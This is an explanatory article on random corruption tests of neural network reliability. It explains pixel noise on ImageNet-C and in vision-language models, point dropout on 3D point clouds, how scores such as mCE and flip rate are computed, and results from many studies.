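# Random input corruption as a reliability test for neural networks: pixel noise, point dropout and character replacement

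## What a random corruption test measures

A random corruption test measures how well a trained neural network performs on imperfect inputs. A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, called weights. The tester takes examples whose correct answers are known, corrupts them at random, runs the network on the corrupted copies and counts how many more mistakes it makes than on the originals. Researchers have run such tests on networks that classify photographs or interpret 3D scans, and on language models, which process and generate text.

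The type of corruption depends on the data. Pixel noise adds a small random amount to the brightness of each pixel in an image. Point dropout deletes random points from a point cloud, the set of 3D coordinates that a laser scanner records when it scans a shape or scene. Character replacement swaps some letters in a text for others, often their neighbours on the keyboard.

### Why accuracy on held-out data is not enough

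Developers usually judge a network by its clean accuracy, which is the share of examples it gets right in a part of the collected data that was set aside before training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes this result as a kind of contract that covers the network's average performance on future data from the same source, but not on data from anywhere else.

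Their main experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices made during training. On ordinary held-out photographs they had nearly the same accuracy, with an average of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A developer who picked the copy with the best accuracy on ordinary photographs would have learned almost nothing about how it handled pixelation. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in varied settings and positions, the standard deviation was only twice that on the ordinary photographs.

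D'Amour and colleagues found the same effect after training ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. When they tested the copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data, the scores varied more than on the standard test set. In two of the copies, confidence had matched accuracy equally well on the familiar cameras, but on the new camera the match was visibly better in one copy than in the other.

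Clean accuracy is still of some use as a guide, though. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. The models' accuracy fell significantly on these sets, but their ranking barely changed. Held-out data can evidently separate a good design from a poor one when the new data are close to the old. They are much less useful for choosing between networks with the same score, or for predicting how much accuracy any of them will lose.

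The direct remedy is to collect and label fresh data from every setting in which the network will work, which is slow and expensive. Deliberately corrupting existing data is a quicker and less expensive substitute because the labels still apply, since a photograph of a dog with some noise on it is still a photograph of a dog. The tester can also control the severity, or strength, of the corruption, which isn't possible with natural data. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) raise the noise in steps of a hundredth, from zero up to the natural spread of each input variable, and plot the resulting error.

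Heavier corruption usually harms performance more, but not for every model. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a test of language models on French text, found that Gemma-3-27B-it lost less accuracy at the high rate of keyboard typos than at the low one. Another measure, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability, still got worse.

### What counts as a corruption

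A corruption is a random change to an input, made without reference to the model, that should leave the correct answer the same. This excludes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered specifically to make a network fail. It is harder to guarantee that the correct answer stays the same. If the noise is so heavy that nobody could find the dog in a photo, a network that answers "cat" has not made an informative mistake, but the test still counts it as one.

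Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the benchmark of damaged photographs from which D'Amour and colleagues took their pixelated images, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They note that fog often obscures an object's class more than a change of brightness does. Ideally, testers would compare each answer with the correct answer for the damaged input, but labels for damaged inputs usually do not exist, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. Testers therefore keep the old label and assume it is still correct.

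That trust can be checked against people. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) showed about 2,000 participants original and altered photographs for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. They then measured how much visual change it took for human accuracy to drop significantly, on a scale from 0 (no visible harm) to 1. People tolerated random noise up to 0.91 but random shifts of colour only up to 0.48. By this measure, the brightness changes in ImageNet-C exceeded the human threshold, while its noise, defocus blur and frost stayed below it. People may therefore make some of the same errors as networks at extreme brightness. The thresholds come from a single yes-or-no task and very brief glimpses, so they are not general limits of human vision.

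Text has no such safe range, since one wrong letter can turn a word into a different word. For *perturber*, a library of text edits, Tran (2026) had a language model judge whether each edit preserved the meaning. Layout changes passed every time. Word-level edits, which include typos and dropped words, passed 74% of the time, and edits that alter the content on purpose passed 15%. The judge is fallible and the sample was only 313 pairs, but the 74% rate suggests that some of the "errors" in a typo test are reasonable answers to a changed question.

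Testers also keep the label correct by restricting which parts of the input they corrupt. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes adding typos only to the wording of a problem, leaving the instructions and answer-format markers intact. Levene and Harris, whose data include patient records, add noise only to numerical entries. They note that changing a patient's recorded gender would completely alter the meaning of the record.

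### The average case and the worst case

Three formulas fix the vocabulary. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ an input with correct answer $y$, and $\mathcal{D}$ the source of the data. Clean accuracy is the probability of a correct answer on an undamaged input:

$$A_{\text{clean}} = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(x)=y\big)$$

Corruption robustness, as Hendrycks and Dietterich define it, is the same probability after a corruption $c$, averaged over corruptions drawn from a set $C$:

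$$A_{\text{corr}} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big]$$

Adversarial robustness replaces the average over changes with a minimum:

$$A_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le b}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)\Big]$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the input, $b$ is the largest size allowed, and the symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An input counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every allowed change. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the minimum outside the probability, which, read literally, means the same change is applied to all inputs. The version above follows Wang and colleagues, who choose the worst change separately for each input, as attacks do in practice.

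Under the definition of corruption robustness, each corruption $c$ should be drawn as often as it occurs in the world. Nobody knows those frequencies, so in practice $C$ is a list that somebody chose, and the score depends on that choice. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) argues that the quality of the estimate depends heavily on which corruptions are on the list. The formula is also used beyond photographs. *AgentHijack* (2026) applies the same average to AI agents that operate a computer, and corrupts the environment in which the agent works.

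A tester estimates the average by drawing a few random corruptions for each input and counting the correct answers. Wang and colleagues found that one draw per input is often enough, because the estimation errors for individual inputs cancel out over a large dataset. The minimum is harder to estimate because it requires a search, and a search that finds no failure may have missed one.

If every random corruption stays within the size limit, adversarial robustness can never exceed corruption robustness, since a minimum cannot exceed an average. The gap can be very wide. In *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, Si and Zhang (2026) studied systems that infer a text-editing program from a few examples. These systems are not neural networks, but they illustrate the gap clearly. In a small trial, one well-chosen edit to the examples changed the outcome on all eight tasks, while random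 typos changed it 10.3% of the time.

Developers need different measures of reliability depending on where failures come from. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) ties the worst case to security, where someone is actively looking for an input that breaks the system. Zhao argues that when no one is doing so, it is enough to keep the probability of failure below an acceptable level. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans made on imperfect equipment. Suppose one network is right under every allowed change on 80% of scans, but is wrong half the time under random noise on the other 20%, so that it is right 90% of the time overall under random noise. A second network that is right 95% of the time under the same noise would misdiagnose half as many patients, even if an attacker could break it on far more scans.

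### Accuracy drop and changed predictions

This invented example shows how a tester turns a classifier's answers into a score. The classifier sorts ten photographs by the kind of animal they show. The tester makes three noisy copies of each photograph, which gives 30 damaged inputs.

| Photograph | Undamaged | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Correct | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 (each) | right | right | right | right | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
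| 6 | right | right | right | wrong | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| 7 | right | right | wrong | wrong | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 9 | wrong | right | right | same wrong answer | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| 10 | wrong | right | new wrong answer | same wrong answer | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Clean accuracy is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Under noise the classifier gets 21 of 30 right, or 70%, so accuracy drops by 10 percentage points. Yet 10 of the 30 predictions, a third, differ from the prediction on the undamaged photograph. Six went from right to wrong, three from wrong to right, and one from one wrong answer to another. The accuracy drop is the first count minus the second, (6 − 3)/30. The share of changed predictions is the sum of all three, (6 + 3 + 1)/30, so it can never be smaller than the drop. The table also gives a crude worst-case accuracy of 50% if each photograph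 is scored by its worst copy, because the classifier gets all three noisy copies right for only five photographs.

The number of changed answers and the net change in accuracy also differ in real systems. One edit in Tran's library replaces words with others that people easily confuse. It changed around fifty answers on each language model tested, but its net effect on accuracy was always close to zero. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) inserted false health claims into questions, which is not random damage, but the same arithmetic applies. Two small models each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen2.5-7B lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8. More of Qwen's changes were from one wrong answer to another. According to *Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small language models,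 such changes become more common as accuracy falls because there are more wrong answers that can change.

Many language models give different answers when asked the same undamaged question twice, which complicates the test. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, dealt with this by running each question 20 times with a long passage of random made-up words in front of it and 20 times without, then subtracting the variation expected from chance. In their July 2026 results for GPT-5.5, accuracy on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, was 0.6 points higher with the passage, but the chance of a correct answer to an individual question shifted by 4.9 points on average, up for some and down for others.

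Counting changed predictions is practical because it needs no labels. But a network that gives the same wrong answer to every input never changes its prediction and, as Wang and colleagues note, would get a perfect score. The count is therefore meaningful only alongside an accuracy figure.

### Noise in other places

A corruption test keeps a trained network fixed and changes only its inputs. Levene and Harris treat the network as a black box, so the tester needs no access to its internal workings. Other uses of random noise in machine learning have similar names and can be confused with this test.

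Some researchers disturb a model's weights instead of its inputs. *Bits or permutations?* compares the effects of rounding the weights to fewer digits, which saves memory, and adding random noise of matching size to them. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, scored 35.1% after rounding, and 38.6% and 33.4% after two separate draws of noise. The questions stayed the same throughout, so these scores measure how well the model tolerates changes to its weights, not how well it handles blurred photographs or misspelled text.

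Noise added during training has a different purpose, which is to make the network sturdier. It is a form of data augmentation, meaning training on altered copies of the data. Wang and colleagues show that it takes no more computation than ordinary training. It affects how to interpret a later test, because a network trained on a particular kind of noise may do well on that noise but no better on anything else. For this reason, Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on the corruptions in their benchmark and asked anyone who did so to state it clearly.

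## Pixel noise: how images are corrupted and scored

The simplest way to damage a photograph at random is to nudge the value of every pixel. With Gaussian noise, whose values follow a bell curve, the test takes five steps:

1. Divide each pixel value by 255, so that black becomes 0 and white becomes 1. A colour photograph has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue.
2. Choose the severity, which here is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the bell curve.
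3. Draw a random number for each value, independently of all the others, and add it.
4. Clip the results, which means setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.
5. Run the network on the noisy picture and compare its answer with the original label.

At $\sigma = 0.1$, random noise might add 0.07 to a light grey value of 0.80, making it 0.87. The same noise would raise a value of 0.95 to 1.02, which is then clipped to 1. Many networks rescale their inputs again before the first layer. The noise has to be added before that step, because otherwise $\sigma$ no longer refers to the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

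Other kinds of noise change only the third step. Uniform noise makes every number between $-a$ and $a$ equally likely. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light particles at a camera sensor. The tester multiplies a pixel value $x$ by a constant $c$, draws a random count from the Poisson distribution with average $cx$, and divides the count by $c$. The Poisson distribution describes how many independent chance events happen in a fixed time. A smaller $c$ simulates fewer particles and makes the picture grainier. Impulse noise leaves most pixels unchanged and sets a random fraction $p$ to an extreme value. Its black-and-white form is called salt-and-pepper noise.

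### Comparing doses

The settings $\sigma$, $a$, $c$ and $p$ are not on the same scale, so a tester who uses $a = 0.1$ on one network and $\sigma = 0.1$ on another has treated them differently. A common yardstick is the root-mean-square change, the square root of the average squared change to a pixel value. For noise that averages zero, this equals the standard deviation. For uniform noise it is

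$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2a}\int_{-a}^{a}u^2\,du}=\frac{a}{\sqrt{3}}\approx 0.58\,a$$

Uniform noise needs $a \approx 0.173$ to match the root-mean-square change in pixel value from Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$. For shot noise this change is $\sqrt{x/c}$, which grows with the brightness of the pixel. For salt-and-pepper noise with equal amounts of black and white, it is $\sqrt{p}/2$ on a mid-grey pixel. On mid-grey, $\sigma = 0.1$, $a = 0.173$, $c = 50$ and $p = 4\%$ therefore all produce about the same change. They may still differ in difficulty, because salt-and-pepper noise at 4% leaves 96% of the pixels intact, while Gaussian noise changes nearly all of them.

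Clipping reduces the noise most in very dark or very bright areas, so a night scene receives less noise than an evenly lit portrait at the same $\sigma$. On a pure black pixel, half of all Gaussian draws are negative and have no effect, so the root-mean-square change falls to 71% of $\sigma$ and the pixel becomes brighter on average. Clipping rarely affects mid-grey pixels at $\sigma = 0.1$, but at $\sigma = 0.4$ it affects about a fifth of the draws and reduces the root-mean-square change to 0.33.

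Saving the picture as a JPEG can matter even more. The files in ImageNet-C are lightly compressed, which discards some fine detail and adds small errors, so the noise is no longer independent from pixel to pixel. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect by testing models on the same corruptions applied in memory and loaded from the published files. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, an Inception v3 image classifier trained on such noise got 57% of the in-memory images right and 10% of the saved ones, though people can hardly see the difference between the two sets.

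Averaged over all five severities of Gaussian noise, the ordinary version's accuracy fell from 40.3% in memory to 36.6% on the files, while the noise-trained version's fell from 67.5% to 40.3%. This reduced the noise-trained version's advantage from 27 points to less than 4. The file format can also change which network is more accurate. Under fog at the second severity, Ford and colleagues found the ordinary version more accurate in memory (63.8% against 60.4%) but the noise-trained one more accurate on the files (57.7% against 56.5%). Two ImageNet-C scores are therefore comparable only if both come from the files or both from memory.

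### ImageNet-C and its scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions to ImageNet's held-out photographs. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every photograph.

| Group | Corruptions, with the conditions they imitate |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian (low light), shot (the particle nature of light), impulse (bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion (a moving camera), zoom (a camera rushing towards the object) |
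| Weather | snow, frost on a lens or window, fog, brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Where possible, the corruption varies from picture to picture even at a fixed severity, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern, for example. Developers may not train networks on the 15 corruptions, because the aim was to test whether networks can handle damage that is new to them, the way people cope with an unfamiliar photo filter. They may use ordinary augmentation, such as cropping and mirroring, and other distortions, including uniform noise. Allowing uniform noise is generous, since it closely resembles the Gaussian noise in the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four extra corruptions for tuning methods: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and altered colour saturation.

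Scoring starts with the error rate $E^f_{s,c}$ of a network $f$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error compares the network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

$$\text{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's error compensates for some corruptions being much harder than others, but it also gives them different weights. AlexNet's error was 56.5% under changed brightness and 92.3% under impulse noise, so an extra percentage point of error on brightness raises a network's mCE about 1.6 times as much as an extra point on impulse noise.

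A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any photograph, damaged or not. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the error on clean photographs first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

Its average over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE.

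The Gaussian-noise results of ResNet-50 show how the two measures can disagree. Its corruption error was 80, meaning 80% of AlexNet's average error of 88.6%, or about 70.9%. The rest follows from the clean error rates:

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on clean photographs | 43.5% | 23.9% |
| Average error under Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Added error | 45.1 points | 47.0 points |
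| Share of clean accuracy lost | 80% | 62% |

ResNet-50 made fewer errors than AlexNet on noisy images, but the noise raised its error rate slightly more, by 47.0 percentage points versus 45.1 for AlexNet. Its relative corruption error is the ratio of these increases, 104%, compared with 100% for AlexNet.

The same pattern held across the benchmark. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, mCE fell from 100 to 76.7, while relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0. Several networks designed between the two had even higher relative mCE, including VGG-11 at 123.3. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that networks had improved on corrupted photographs mostly because they had become more accurate in general, and that their robustness had barely changed.

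That conclusion depends on measuring losses in percentage points, which penalizes accurate networks because they have more accuracy to lose. AlexNet classified 56.5% of clean photographs correctly, so it could lose at most 56.5 points. The published error rates imply that AlexNet averaged about 21% correct over the whole benchmark and ResNet-50 about 39%. AlexNet therefore kept 37% of its clean accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 51%, which suggests real progress. Relative mCE also becomes large when AlexNet loses little accuracy. JPEG compression added only 17 points to AlexNet's error, so the small network SqueezeNet scored 229 on that corruption.

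Larger networks in the same study improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101 reached an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1. DenseNet-121 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but had a better mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8). Clean accuracy explained much of the corruption score in 2019, but some designs were more robust than their accuracy alone would suggest.

### Changed answers in ImageNet-P

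A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, counts changed predictions instead of errors. Each photograph becomes a sequence of more than 30 frames. In most sequences, every frame is a slight alteration of the one before, for instance a shift by one pixel or a small rotation. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the answer changes:

$$\text{FP}^f=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left(f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\right)$$

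Each noisy frame adds new, faint noise to the clean photograph. Because these frames have no natural order, each is compared with the clean first frame instead of the frame before it. A model's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's.

On Gaussian noise, AlexNet changed its answer 23.65% of the time. ResNet-50 had a flip rate of 59, so it changed its answer on about 14% of frames, although the noise was much fainter than in ImageNet-C. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P also rank networks differently. Hendrycks and Dietterich found VGG-19 worse than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C (88.9 against 84.7) but steadier on ImageNet-P (an average flip rate of 66.9 against 72.8).

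### ImageNet-C scores in 2025 and 2026

Better training has since lowered mCE considerably, even for old designs. In *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary ResNet-50 again had an mCE of 76.7, while the same design with a modern training recipe, which includes stronger data augmentation, reached 66.5. ConvNeXt-Base, a design from 2022, reached 53.6. Yang and colleagues lowered that to 50.7 with a method that keeps the filters near the network's input whose responses change least under corruption and replaces the rest with flipped and shuffled copies of them, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 84.0% to 82.9%.

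Models trained on very large image collections do much better. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a model with seven billion weights, trained on images without labels. Its developers froze the model, trained a simple classifier on top of it using ordinary ImageNet photographs, and did the same with competing models. On ImageNet-C, where lower is better, DINOv3 scored 19.6, PEcore 22.7, DINOv2 24.1 and SigLIP 2 30.0. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7 and a plain error rate of about 61%, so DINOv3's score is far lower whichever of the two measures it represents. However, the training data for such large models may have included noisy and blurred pictures, a concern that helped motivate the 2025 benchmark LAION-C.

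The scores also no longer follow clean accuracy as closely as they did in 2019, when networks with similar accuracy on clean photographs had similar corruption errors. In the *DINOv3* comparison, SigLIP 2 was slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs (89.1% against 88.4%), but its corruption error was about 50% higher.

### Noise and blur in vision-language models

Unlike classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, vision-language models answer questions about a picture in text, so they can sometimes work out the answer despite a bad picture or guess it from the question's wording. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. The results date from March 2026. All 11 are fairly small models with downloadable weights, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

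The benchmark has 42 corruptions at three severities and seven changes that are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. The seven include mirroring a picture and inverting its colours. None of them is random, and some can change the correct answer, since mirroring changes which object is on the left. Of the multiple-choice questions, 869 come from MMBench, which mostly requires looking at the picture, and 532 come from MMMU-Pro, which requires more specialist knowledge and reasoning. The wording of the questions stays the same in every setting. The main results cover nine of the eleven models, which answered directly. The other two are "thinking" versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering.

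Saxena and colleagues argue that an average over so many settings would hide the dangerous ones, so they also report two measures of large losses. The worst-case drop is the largest loss of accuracy in any of the 133 settings. The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy. InternVL3.5-4B, for example, answered 86.3% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images, so a loss of more than 8.6 points counted as a severe failure. This happened in 13 settings, or 9.8%. Qwen3-VL-30B's rate was 3.8%. The worst-case drop does not measure adversarial robustness, because it is taken over a fixed list of settings and accuracy in each is averaged over all the questions.

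On MMBench, strong upsampling, which enlarges the picture by interpolating between its pixels, lowered every model's score the most, by 26 to 34 points. Enlarging a picture need not destroy any information, so part of the drop may come from how the software or the model handles the enlarged picture. Frosted-glass blur at its mildest setting lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, while strong JPEG compression lowered scores for the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families by less than one point. Saxena and colleagues suspect the cause is how these models cut a picture into small square patches before processing it. Distorted edges could disrupt the patches more than noise or faded colours do, but the benchmark does not test that explanation directly.

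The mildest glass blur did more harm than the strongest. For the InternVL3.5 family, the loss shrank from 9.8 to 8.3 to 7.1 points as severity rose. Like real frosted glass, glass blur both scrambles and softens a picture, but the benchmark's severity setting changes only the width of the blur. A wider blur may smooth over the scrambled pixels.

Such reversals, in which a stronger setting did less harm than the next weaker one, occurred at least once in 30% of the combinations of model and corruption on MMBench and in 56% on MMMU-Pro. But a difference of one question counts as a reversal, and most of the losses on MMMU-Pro were no larger than one point. Using the same random draw for every model makes the results repeatable, but a different draw or another sample of questions could reverse many of these small differences. The glass-blur result is much more reliable, because all nine models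 lost between 5 and 11 points on MMBench at the mildest setting.

The results depend heavily on how much noise is added. The table converts the benchmark's settings into root-mean-square changes to a mid-grey pixel before clipping. The conversion assumes that the shot-noise setting is the constant $c$ in the procedure above.

| Noise | Dose at low, middle and high severity | Effect on MMBench accuracy |
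|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 | A gain of 0.1 to 0.2 points at low severity; not among any model's five worst corruptions at any severity |
| Salt-and-pepper | 0.05, 0.10, 0.14 | Not among any model's five worst corruptions at any severity |
| Shot | 0.14, 0.22, 0.32 | At high severity, a loss of 5.1 points for Qwen3-VL, 5.6 for Molmo2, 12.4 for InternVL3.5 and 12.9 for Gemma 3 |

By this measure, the strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark is weaker than the mildest shot noise. It is also weak by older standards, since Ford and colleagues tested classifiers at standard deviations up to 0.8. The benchmark therefore shows that these models tolerate light Gaussian noise well, but not that they tolerate strong noise. Under about three times as much noise, two of the four families lose more than 12 points. Salt-and-pepper noise also had little effect on MMMU-Pro. Its largest listed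 effect was a loss of 2.2 points, for Qwen3-VL-4B at high severity.

Saxena and colleagues also compute an mCE on MMBench, using Gemma-3-12B instead of AlexNet as the baseline. Qwen3-VL-30B has the best score, 62.9. Its error on clean pictures was 63% of Gemma's (9.3% against 14.7%), so the mCE adds almost no information beyond clean accuracy. For most of the other models, the mCE is similarly close to the clean-error ratio, because so many of the 133 corruption settings do little harm that the average error stays close to the clean error. InternVL3.5-8B is the clearest exception, with a clean error 74% of Gemma's and an mCE of 81.2.

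A small loss in accuracy can also mean that a model was hardly using the picture. Saxena and colleagues tested this by asking the same questions without the pictures. Accuracy across the nine models fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench but 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro without pictures, and its average accuracy there was slightly higher with corrupted pictures than with clean ones. Qwen3-VL-8B lost at most 9.0 points to any corruption on MMMU-Pro when it answered directly. Its thinking version scored 50.0% with clean pictures, compared with 35.2% for direct answering, but lost 23.1 points under strong upsampling.

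## Point dropout: how 3D scans are thinned and why many models survive it

Point dropout deletes points from a 3D scan at random, whereas pixel noise changes the pixels of a photograph without removing any. Random deletion is the simplest way to imitate how a real scan can lose data, for instance when metal reflects the laser away or another object blocks the view.

Most of these tests use ModelNet40, a collection of 12,311 computer-designed shapes in 40 categories, of which 2,468 are for testing. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, used it to test one of the first networks that work directly on point clouds. A dropout test on these shapes takes five steps:

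1. Scatter 1,024 points at random over the surface of a shape, in proportion to the area of each face.
2. Shift and scale the cloud so that it fits inside a sphere of radius 1.
3. Choose the severity, which here is the share $q$ of points to delete.
4. For each point, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and delete the point if the number is below $q$.
5. Run the network on the surviving points and compare its answer with the shape's category.

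Some testers delete an exact number of points instead. The difference is small because independent deletion at $q = 0.5$ leaves 512 points on average, with a standard deviation of 16.

### Even thinning is often an easier test

Many researchers thin point clouds by farthest point sampling. They keep one point, then repeatedly add whichever remaining point is farthest from all those already kept, until the cloud has the required size. Only the first choice can be random. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) notes that the result covers a shape better than the same number of randomly chosen points. Random deletion leaves clumps and holes and can remove nearly all the points from a thin part such as a table leg, while farthest point sampling keeps points spread across the whole shape.

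With half the points missing, PointNet lost 2.4 percentage points of accuracy under farthest point sampling, which spaces points evenly, and 3.8 under random sampling. Qi and colleagues appear to have used farthest point sampling to pick the original 1,024 points, not the points that were kept, so this is only indirect evidence that evenly thinned scans are easier to classify.

A network can look almost immune to missing data when the points are removed evenly. *VV-NET* (Meng, Gao and colleagues, 2018) tested a network that labels the parts of an object, such as the legs and seat of a chair. Its accuracy was 92.47% on full clouds, 92.48% with three quarters of the points removed and 91.70% with seven eighths removed. Evenly thinned clouds resemble low-resolution scans, so these figures are good evidence for that case but weak evidence for scans with holes in them.

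### The first tests

The best-known early result compares PointNet with VoxNet, an older network that first converts the point cloud into a grid of 32 × 32 × 32 cells and marks each cell as full or empty. Qi and colleagues trained both on clouds of 1,024 points and then deleted points at random. With half the points gone, PointNet's accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points, while VoxNet's fell from 86.3% to 46.0%. VoxNet had an advantage in this test because it averaged its predictions over 12 views of each shape, while PointNet used only one.

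The grid is a likely explanation. It has 32,768 cells, so 1,024 points can fill at most about 3% of them. Many full cells probably hold a single point, and deleting that point switches the cell to empty. Meng and colleagues also used a grid, but each cell's value fell smoothly with its distance to the nearest point. When that point is deleted, the cell's value depends on the next-nearest point instead and drops only slightly. The full-or-empty marking may therefore have done more harm than the grid itself, although the two studies differ in task and in how they thinned the clouds.

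PointNet++, the 2017 successor to PointNet, was more accurate on full clouds (90.7% against 89.2%) because it analyses small neighbourhoods of points before combining them into a whole. But a basic version with a single neighbourhood size failed on sparse clouds, where a neighbourhood may contain too few points to show any pattern. Qi and colleagues therefore let the network combine neighbourhoods of several sizes and added point dropout to the training. For each training cloud, they drew a deletion rate between 0 and 95%, then deleted each point with that probability.

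With both changes, cutting the test clouds from 1,024 points to 256 reduced accuracy by less than 1%. This 75% loss of points was well within the range used in training. The basic version also coped with sparse clouds once its training included dropout, so much of the robustness evidently came from the training rather than the design.

There was some sign that the benefit extended to scans that grow sparser with distance. Qi and colleagues simulated scans of furnished rooms from a camera 1.5 metres above the floor, which gave dense points nearby and sparse ones far away. The basic version became much less accurate at labelling the objects in these rooms. The version with several neighbourhood sizes and dropout training was only slightly affected, even though its training clouds had lost points at random.

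### Down to 128 points

Removing half the points lowers accuracy only slightly for most of these networks, and the differences between them become clear only when far fewer points remain. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-scale Geometry-aware Transformer for 3D Point Cloud Classification*, thinned ModelNet40 shapes by farthest point sampling. At 512 points, their own network's accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points, PointNet++'s by 1.8 and PointNet's by 2.4. At 128 points, their network still classified 89.5% of the shapes correctly and PointNet++ 83.6%, but PointNet only about 60%.

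Accuracy can fall sharply as points are removed. In *A Robust Point Cloud Analysis Framework Inspired By Primary Visual Cortex* (June 2026), Dang, Pan and colleagues tested PointMLP, a conventional network, against two of their own designs, DC-CCNN and DC-CCNN++. The table gives the three networks' accuracy on ModelNet40 as the number of points shrinks.

| Points left | PointMLP | DC-CCNN | DC-CCNN++ |
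|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.2% | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| 512 | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.2% |
| 256 | 86.6% | 89.7% | 92.1% |
| 200 | 75.9% | 83.8% | 91.5% |
| 150 | 51.7% | 71.5% | 90.8% |
| 128 | 37.8% | 60.3% | 89.5% |

The three networks score within half a percentage point of each other on full clouds and on clouds thinned to 512 points, half the original number. At 128 points, their scores are more than 50 percentage points apart. Someone who stopped the test at 512 points would have concluded that all three were equally robust.

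DC-CCNN++ differs from DC-CCNN in two design features, both loosely modelled on the brain, and in its training, which gradually introduces thinned clouds, noise, occlusion and rotation. Dang and colleagues also tested each change separately. At 128 points, either design change raised DC-CCNN's accuracy from 60.3% to about 63%, while the new training raised it to 90.6%, slightly above the full DC-CCNN++. As with PointNet++, nearly all of the gain came from including thinned clouds in the training data.

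### Why a maximum survives deletion

PointNet's resistance to dropout in 2016 did not depend on training of this kind. It came largely from the way the network combines its points. PointNet first applies the same small network $h$ to each point $x$ separately, which turns its three coordinates into $K$ numbers, or features. It then keeps only the largest value of each feature over the whole cloud $S$:

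$$u_j(S)=\max_{x\in S}h_j(x),\qquad j=1,\dots,K$$

A final network $\gamma$ turns these $K$ maxima into an answer, $f(S)=\gamma(u(S))$. One feature might respond to points near the tip of an aeroplane's wing. Only the point with the highest response affects that feature.

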